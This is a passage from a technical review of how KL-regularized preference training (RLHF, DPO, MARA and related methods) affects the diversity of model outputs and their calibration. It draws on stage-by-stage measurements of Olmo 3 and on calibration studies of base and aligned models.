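Results for two responses also exaggerate how concentrated a policy over long texts must be. Suppose one response has a reward 0.5 higher than each of a million others, and all have equal reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, it is 148 times as likely as any one of the others but has only 0.015 percent of the total probability. At β = 0.01, it has nearly all of the probability. The variety left at the optimum therefore depends on how many responses have rewards within a few multiples of β of the highest reward.

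### When the optimum itself lacks variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* whether the optimal policy gives high probability to all high-reward responses. They use the ratio of two responses' probabilities to identify when it does not.

If two responses have equal reference probabilities but different rewards, a small β makes the higher-reward one far more likely. At β = 0.001, which has been described as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

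If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was under the reference policy, whatever β is. This is typical of mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose a problem has only two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02. Lowering β removes the wrong answers, and the two correct ones approach 0.94 and 0.06, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1. Calling this collapse is somewhat misleading, since the optimum preserves an imbalance between correct answers that the reference policy already had.

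If both differ, one value of β makes the two responses equally likely:

β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, they are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the response with the higher reward would be about 10¹⁰ times as likely as the other.

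Their correction, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. It picks an anchor z, the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

At β = 0.1, the rarer of the two correct answers above gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27, which exactly offsets its lower reference probability.

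In a test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the runs without MARA ended up producing a single answer, whereas many runs with MARA produced both about equally often. This is better evidence that MARA reduces collapse than that the optimum causes it. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio of 1s to 2s, and the starting model favoured 1. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2, so something other than the optimum must have driven at least those runs.

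In a chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary reinforcement learning caused little collapse. The average number of distinct answers was 4.0 before training and 3.9 to 4.0 after. MARA raised it to 4.1 with the usual KL penalty and 4.6 with the reversed one, with standard errors of about 0.25, but did not increase diversity measured by text embeddings. In a drug-design task, MARA yielded about 4 percent more distinct high-reward molecules at the lower of two reward thresholds, but their structures were no more varied overall.

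### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π_opt), and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes the policy concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives a similar explanation and instead approximates the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_opt ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches π_opt whichever direction it minimizes.

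The direction does matter if the model cannot represent the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as β shrinks, any advantage in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Suppose a varied policy gives valid answers 98 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, and a narrow one 99 percent of the time at a divergence of 5. The narrow policy scores better when β is below 0.0025, because its 0.01 gain in validity then exceeds its extra KL penalty of 4β. The best policy the model can represent is then narrow, even though the exact optimum might be varied.

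Changing the penalty itself to KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the optimum, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive as βπ_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They conclude that the kind of KL penalty matters less for variety than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Yet in the 60/40 example, their formula gives the less popular response 11 percent at β = 0.1 and 1.2 percent at β = 0.01, compared with 1.7 percent and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the usual penalty. With the new penalty, its share falls in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β. This supports Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy for lost variety.

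### Training without a KL penalty

Without regularization, the optimal policy always gives a response with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 51/49 preference is then enough for one response to get all the probability.

If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split between them is optimal, and the training process determines which one the policy reaches. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how it does so when each outcome has its own logit:

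d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here the advantage a_i is outcome i's reward minus the policy's average reward. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, so a common outcome gains more than a rare one with the same reward. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and a wrong one starts at 0.68. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities has grown from 15 to about 200. This growth is an implicit bias of gradient ascent, since the objective does not depend on how probability is divided between the two correct answers.

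Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards or a KL penalty. But if all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and exact gradient ascent changes nothing. A KL penalty in effect replaces each reward r_i with r_i − β log(p_i/π_ref,i). These penalized rewards are all equal at the RLHF optimum, so the policy stops moving there. Sinha and colleagues also claim that the probability ratios must grow exponentially, but they don't have to. With two outcomes, the favoured one's advantage shrinks as it takes over, and its odds eventually grow only in proportion to t.

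Their mechanism could still explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended up more collapsed than the optimum. At β = 0.01, a hundredfold departure from the reference ratio changes the penalized reward by only 0.05, which noisy updates can easily outweigh.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current sample, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to the rewards. They added it to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several responses to the same prompt. On three tasks with many valid solutions, the share of solutions the trained model found rose from 16 to 44 percent, from 32 to 90 percent and from 10 to 61 percent. The remedy requires outcomes that repeat often enough for their frequencies to be estimated, which rarely happens in free-form text. Proportional probabilities can also be too even. If one answer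 has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have a reward of 0.5, the best answer has a probability of only 2 percent.

A developer can also remove the penalty by accident. Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the estimate's effect depends on where the code applies it. Subtracting log(π/π_ref) from the reward gives the correct gradient on average if the samples come from the current policy. Adding the same term to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the term only adds noise. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way was unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. The gradient from GRPO's usual estimator does not average zero, but it is also biased, so the formula for π_opt may not describe what a GRPO run approaches.

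### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other charges the policy for responses that the reference policy finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give them separate coefficients, α for entropy and β for the reference, which changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = β recovers ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy reproduces a 60/40 preference at any β.

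The drawback is that the reference policy has less influence. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a nonsensical response that the reference makes 10²⁰ times less likely than a good one is only 100 times less likely before accounting for reward. Nonsensical responses vastly outnumber good ones, so together they can take up most of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with entropy alone, a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They then restricted the entropy term to meaningful responses and penalized all others. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

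Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1 worked best. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, with 128 attempts each, their method solved 10 percent more than DPO and 4 percent more than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. However, they trained on preference pairs with a DPO-style loss:

−log σ(α log[π(y_c)/π(y_r)] − β log[π_ref(y_c)/π_ref(y_r)])

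When the pairs are separable, this loss has no finite minimum for any positive α, so α controls the speed of training but does not set a limit. The experiments show that α helps in runs of ordinary length, but they don't test the formula for the optimum.

### A learned reward can make the gap unbounded again

So far the rewards have been fixed. In practice they come from a reward model, which developers train with the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r). This is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reward difference in place of the margin, so on a single separable pair the difference grows like log t.

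RLHF has a finite limit only because developers stop training the reward model before they train the policy. If reward model training stops at t = 1,000,000, the reward difference for an isolated pair is about 13.8. At β = 0.1, this gives the policy a target margin of about 138, which further policy training does not change.

Azar and colleagues point out that a regularized reward model underfits, which explains why the rewards are finite but not why the policy should remain varied. If regularization holds the predicted win probability at 95 percent, the reward difference is 2.9 and the target margin at β = 0.1 is 29, which lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one by a factor of about 10¹³. DPO has the same margin when it predicts the same win probability. RLHF's advantage on a given pair therefore depends on whether the reward model fits the label less closely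 than DPO does.

A DPO run that stops early also underfits. In the replication on Pythia-410M, the gradient factor of 0.28 after 4,500 examples corresponds to a predicted win probability of about 72 percent. Reward models don't always underfit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that their test loss can start rising after a single epoch. Azar and colleagues' argument is more convincing for long runs, because DPO keeps increasing its implied rewards, whereas RLHF trains against fixed rewards.

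A frozen reward model can still be wrong, and the optimal policy magnifies its errors as much as real differences in reward. At β = 0.1, overestimating a response's reward by 1 makes that response about 22,000 times too likely relative to the others.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A policy can thus lose variety because training ran too long or because the objective's optimum lacks variety. DPO on separable pairs and RLHF with an overtrained reward model are examples of the first. Early stopping helps with both DPO and RLHF, provided that in RLHF the developer stops training the reward model early as well as the policy. Label smoothing and losses with a finite target, such as IPO, prevent the reward margin from growing without bound, although a finite target can still be sharp.

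If the optimum itself is undesirable, a developer has to change it by raising β, weighting entropy separately, using another divergence or adjusting the rewards. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping cannot fully remove the bias because the target itself is biased, but in the two-response model it can nearly do so. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, a policy stopped at t ≈ 4.3 gives the favoured response a probability of about 60 percent for a 60/40 preference and 78 percent for an 80/20 one. With unequal reference probabilities, different prompts would need different stopping times.

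A developer can use the margin equation to tell the causes apart by computing the target margin for any two responses from their rewards and β, then comparing it with the trained model's margin. If the margins match and the policy still lacks variety, more careful optimization won't help. If the trained model's margin is well past the target, as it must have been in the runs that settled on 2, the first things to check are the KL estimator and the sampling.

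## Output diversity measured after each training stage

Preference-trained models give less varied answers than the pretrained base models they come from, but some or all of this loss may come from the supervised fine-tuning in between. The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after every stage, so outsiders can measure the loss at each one. Almost all of it came before preference training in one version of Olmo 3, and a little more than half did in another.

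### The earlier comparison of supervised training and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF at a KL weight of 0.05. For instruction following, they used existing models with similar training. They sampled 16 answers from each model for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

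Variety was measured in three ways. The lexical measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens across the 16 answers and divides by the number expected by chance, to correct for length. The semantic measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. The third measure uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from different answers entail or contradict each other, and more contradictions mean a higher score.

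Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. On some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike. The RLHF models did better than the supervised ones on unfamiliar inputs, so they describe a tradeoff between generalization and diversity. However, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

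The comparison started from the supervised model, so it could not show what diversity supervised training had already removed. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity at each step of the pipeline. It found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs.

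### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most detailed stage-by-stage measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compare 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

- The Think lineage learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
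- The Instruct lineage started from the supervised Think model. It had a second round of supervised training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, story writing and questions about values. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, for about 500 prompts on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. This lowered the base model's semantic diversity by only 11 percent compared with its recommended settings.

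They also report the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers computed from the same embeddings as the semantic measure. It is 1 if all 16 answers are identical and 16 if they are completely unrelated. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.88, the score is 1.9, even if all 16 texts are different.

### What each stage removed

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

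| Lineage | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct lineage started from the supervised Think model, a step the Instruct row does not show, so its diversity fell from 100 to 38, rose to 62 after the second round of supervised training, and then fell to 39 and 34. Supervised training can therefore restore diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources but acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

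They explain the small effect of DPO in the Think lineage by suggesting that little variety was left to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed about 11 percent of the Think model's remaining variety and 37 percent of the Instruct model's. They also suggest that a collapsed model gets small DPO gradients because the chosen and rejected responses both lie near its mode. But the gradient's factor σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 for every pair, and according to Lambert, the responses came from two Qwen models, not from the model in training. The two lineages also used different preference data, since the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

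The averages conceal large differences between tasks. In the Instruct lineage:

| Task | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
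| PRISM (values) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| WildBench (user requests) | −61 | −2 | −1 |

DPO removed more variety than supervised training did on news summaries, TruthfulQA, CRUXEval, and algebra and geometry problems. Supervised training removed more on writing programs and following formatting instructions. It also caused most of the loss of variety on stories, values and general requests, even in this lineage.

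The choice of task may explain why other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised training preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40 to 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions, all sampled answers to the same question had the same meaning. TruthfulQA is also one of the tasks on which the Olmo 3 Instruct model lost little diversity in supervised training and a lot under DPO.

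The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it appears that reinforcement learning preserves variety. These models solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56 percent and far below Think's 93 percent. Training that changes accuracy this little may also have little effect on variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. In summarization, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries got much worse, so some of the added variety was probably error. On the other tasks, diversity changed little or fell. The researchers conclude that answering without reasoning never restores diversity, but their summarization results are an exception.

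### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, which few people would consider harmful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct answers. If diversity among correct answers falls as much as diversity among all answers, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers. If it stays the same, the model has only stopped making varied mistakes.

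The paper attributes 83 percent of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests explicit formatting instructions, to narrowing among correct answers. The share is 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for the short programs of MBPP and less than 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test. These shares are uncertain. The paper's table of averages implies higher ones for the final Think model: about 95 percent for IFEval, 70 percent for mathematics and 65 percent for MBPP.

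The comparison also covers different problems for different models, because it only includes problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model was right only 23 percent of the time on geometry problems, so its correct answers come mostly from the easier ones. Easy problems may allow fewer different solutions, in which case the method underestimates the narrowing.

The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 for Think. Think had little room to improve, but the less diverse model also gained less when accuracy was about the same. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49 percent of the time. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct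 answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

### Low semantic variety is not a deterministic policy

Semantic diversity fell by almost two thirds, but average lexical diversity across the tasks rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for both final models. The post-trained models repeat much the same content in different words.

The theory of separable data predicts that one response takes all the probability, which would make all 16 answers identical. Identical answers contain at most one sixteenth as many distinct token sequences as 16 completely different ones, so the lexical score would be about 0.06. The final Think and Instruct models scored at least 0.32 on every task, even at a temperature that sharpens the policy, so their policies are far from deterministic on these tasks.

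A policy can have high entropy and almost no variety in meaning. Suppose an answer has 50 places where the model chooses between two equally likely synonyms. The model can then write about 10¹⁵ different texts, with an entropy of 34.7 nats, but they all mean the same thing. Measuring diversity with an embedding model would show a collapse that is not visible in the entropy.

The rise in lexical diversity may be partly an artifact, because the score also drops when a single answer repeats itself, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. On story writing, the base model scored 0.23, compared with 0.36 at its recommended settings and 0.80 for Think. The base model's repetition doesn't affect the conclusion that the trained models are not deterministic.

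Measuring entropy would test the prediction directly. Averaging −log π(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens, gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy over whole responses and needs no embedding model. Anyone can compute this estimate for Olmo 3 because its weights are public.

Models can be nearly deterministic when the answer is a single choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94 percent of calls gave the same option, and in some cases its logit exceeded the alternative's by more than 14, which is odds of over a million to one. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following, which can include supervised training as well as preference training.

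### Models that are too varied

The base model is only one possible baseline. For a model that simulates survey respondents, the relevant one is the variety of real people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues compare the two by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(π) = Σ_y π(y | x)²

One measure of output diversity is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target population. A ratio above 1 means the model's outputs are too similar to one another, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied, or over-dispersed.

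Imperfect training can make a model's answers too varied or too uniform. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the first of two answers, so the target collision probability (the chance that two independent samples match) is 0.52. A model that gives both answers even odds has a collision probability of 0.50 and is slightly over-dispersed. Now suppose half of training runs produce a model that chooses the first answer 80 percent of the time, and the other half produce one that chooses it 40 percent of the time. The models match the target of 60 percent on average, but their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60. Random training errors thus make models less diverse on average, while a systematic error can make them more or less diverse.

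Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. When the models wrote programs, their median ratios relative to the structure of accepted human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models varied less than the human solutions and both Qwen models varied more, so post-training doesn't always leave a model with less variety than people.

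Supervised training on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10 percent of 1. Training on fewer examples could do harm, and the ratio for the model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of model and target differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. The bound is informative for short survey answers, but for long responses the divergence can easily exceed 1, and the bound is then uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

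### Defaults and steerability

A model that gives the same kind of answer by default may still give another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side in everyday decisions that involve cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They then measured separately which side each model took by default and whether it could take either side when instructed, which they call steerability.

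Under supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass over the data. Steerability declined more gradually. It also declined under DPO and RLHF, and it was lower at the same number of steps when regularization toward the starting model was weaker. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view.

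Dierking and colleagues reversed the loss by briefly training Llama-3.1 models with near-zero steerability on questions only about which answer expressed which view. Steerability rose above 90 percent, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The questions were worded like the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery.

Prompting alone can also recover variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Narrow default behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to produce varied responses.

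### Four explanations and what they predict

Researchers have proposed at least four causes for the loss of variety, which predict different patterns across the training stages:

| Cause | Supervised training | DPO or RLHF | RL with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow supervised data | Large loss, smaller with broader data | No further loss | No further loss |
| Raters' taste for typical text | No loss | Loss in favour of what the base model already finds likely | No loss |
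| The objective's target | Variety approaches that of the data | Loss down to a level set by rewards and β | Loss of wrong answers |
| Long optimization | Loss grows with repeated passes | Loss grows with training steps | Loss grows with training steps |

Narrow supervised data is the best-supported explanation for the loss of diversity. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models overfit the dominant patterns in small, curated datasets and neglect rarer ones. The Think lineage fits a broader version of this account, since its dataset was large but came from only two teachers. The recovery in the Instruct lineage and the effect of human answers on the survey models also fit. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053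 stories in its post-training data. But narrow supervised data cannot explain why DPO removed so much diversity from the Instruct model's summaries and answers to factual questions.

Raters' preference for typical text could explain some of the loss of diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* assumes that raters reward a response for its true quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model. It estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in the HelpSteer dataset that had equal correctness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. This need not be a bias, because typical text may also be clearer.

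Substituting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the reference policy makes one of two equally good responses twice as likely as the other, the optimal policy makes it about 100 times as likely. However, the estimates of α come from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probabilities of whole responses. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token, the formula should use α divided by the response length. For responses of 100 tokens, γ is then only 1.06, and the ratio of 2 barely changes. The evidence that raters prefer more probable text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this preference causes a large loss of variety.

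The RLHF objective can explain a loss of diversity, because its optimal policy concentrates probability on few responses when the KL penalty's weight, β, is small. The objective's optimum explains less about Olmo 3, because DPO has no finite target on pairs with a single label and the reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty. According to Sinha and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a penalty should reduce the model's diversity. It did so on GSM8K in the Instruct lineage, but diversity rose slightly in the Think lineage. The runs may have been too short for the effect to appear.

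Dierking and colleagues followed individual runs and found that diversity fell further with more steps, which directly supports the idea that longer optimization reduces diversity. But the effect is not specific to preference training, since it also occurred with supervised labels. Karouzos and colleagues measured each stage only at its end, so their results can't show whether diversity was still falling when training stopped.

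### How far this supports the maximum-margin account

The observed loss of diversity is weak evidence that preference training drives models toward a maximum-margin solution. The Think model lost 62 percent of its diversity before preference training, and the Instruct model lost 38 percent, out of a total loss of 66 percent. DPO then increased diversity on GSM8K in the Instruct lineage and on three tasks in the Think lineage. An increase during a short run doesn't contradict a theorem about the limit, but it shows that loss of diversity is not a reliable sign of progress toward that limit.

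The account could in principle apply to supervised training too, since repeated passes over one answer per prompt could make the policy deterministic on the training prompts. But there is a simpler explanation for the large drop in the Think lineage. If a model reproduces the answers of two similar teachers, its answers will vary little even if it matches their distribution perfectly and narrows no further.

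The near-deterministic single choices and the gradual decline in steerability fit the maximum-margin account better. A logit gap of 14 would be expected if training kept separating options long after it had ranked them. However, a large gap measured once does not show that the gap is still growing or that preference training produced it.

A more direct test would be to continue DPO from the supervised Instruct model for hundreds of epochs at a constant learning rate and estimate the policy's entropy after every tenfold increase in steps. A second run could continue supervised training for the same number of updates, to separate the effect of the preference pairs from the effect of long training.

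## Confidence and accuracy after preference training

People call a model overconfident for three different reasons. It may always give the same answer to a question, which in effect assigns that answer a probability of 1, even though the answer is not always right. It may also overestimate how many people share a preference, or claim to be 90 percent sure and be right half the time. Growing margins directly imply only that the model overestimates how many people share a preference, but most published measurements concern answers to factual questions.

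### Preferences, answers and stated confidence

Preference confidence is σ(βm), the modelled probability that a person would choose one response over the other. It is calibrated if it matches the share of people who choose that response. Answer confidence is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice test, and it should match how often answers given that probability are correct. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and that users normally see only the stated confidence.

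Margin theory directly predicts preference confidence, but it predicts answer confidence only if the answers form preference pairs. It predicts nothing definite about stated confidence, because a nearly deterministic model could write "I am 60 percent sure" with probability close to 1.

### When 70 percent of people prefer one response

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B. The margin is calibrated when σ(βm) = 0.7, so

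m = (1/β) log(0.7/0.3)

which is about 8.5 at β = 0.1. If the dataset has a single label for this pair, and it favours A, training has no reason to stop there. The gradient's factor σ(−βm) is still 0.3, and only labels from the dissenting 30 percent could balance it. The table uses the equation for an isolated pair:

| Margin | Implied share preferring A | Training time t | Expected loss on a new rater's label |
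|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 8.5 | 70% | 220 | 0.611 |
| 18 | 86% | 690 | 0.693 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 15,200 | 1.507 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 2,200,000 | 3.000 |

The expected loss is lowest at the calibrated margin and returns to its starting value at a margin of 18. Beyond 18, the model still ranks the more popular response first, but its probabilities predict new raters' choices worse than even odds would.

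The single label can also come from the minority. Across many such pairs, a model that memorizes every label becomes almost certain of each one, but a second rater would agree with only 58 percent of them (0.7² + 0.3²). *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes a related point about individual raters. When opinion is divided, an all-or-nothing judgment scores worse than the true share under any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score only for the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, the average error here is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. Label smoothing at 0.3 would cap this margin at 8.5, but it would make the model underconfident about pairs on which everyone agrees.

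A large margin does not necessarily indicate overconfidence. The very large DPO margins that Xu and colleagues measured came from pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, where near-certainty is appropriate. Preference confidence depends on β as well as the margin. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the widest mean margin, 152 at β = 0.0025, corresponds to a probability of 59 percent, while the narrowest, 12 at β = 0.3, corresponds to 97 percent.

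Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what reward models predict when raters disagree. They found diverging preferences in 39 percent of response pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair. Most of the disagreement reflected differences in taste or ambiguous prompts rather than mistakes. They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

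This is a failure to recognize disagreement, but the models were not close to certainty. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, which is probably too low. Training on every rater's label instead lowered this to 0.67, and lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters considered ties. These drops fit the theory, since taking the majority vote removes the contradictory labels that would limit the margin, but their size suggests that reward models are far from the limit after ordinary training. Developers can also correct preference confidence after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) does this by grouping an existing preference model's predictions into bins and replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.

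### Calibration before and after alignment

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew attention to the effect of alignment on answer confidence by including calibration plots from before and after RLHF. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after RLHF. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3.

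*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error was 6.2 percent for the base models and 19.3 percent for the tuned ones, even though accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The tuned models' average error rose to 22.0 percent when the questions were in the chat format that these models normally use. In that format, the error of individual models ranged from 10.9 percent for Llama 3.1 70B to 42.1 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

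In both comparisons, the finished models are less well calibrated than the base models. The comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the finished models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning and, in many cases, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### Calibration-restoring fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse that spreads from the training pairs to the options of multiple-choice questions. Their experiments mainly test a remedy. They took four aligned models and trained each for five epochs on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets, with an ordinary supervised loss on the correct letter. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single constant. The table gives calibration errors on 2,000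 other questions from the same datasets, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Aligned | Temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% (62%) | 11.3% (62%) | 2.4% (64%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% (43%) | 6.0% (43%) | 3.8% (45%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% (62%) | 6.7% (62%) | 5.4% (66%) |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% (63%) | 8.0% (63%) | 6.5% (65%) |

The fine-tuned models were also better calibrated on ARC-Challenge, a science test they were not trained on. When GPT-4 compared their answers to general requests with those of the original models, the fine-tuned models won between 46 and 62 percent of the time. The models can therefore be less overconfident and still keep what they learned from preferences.

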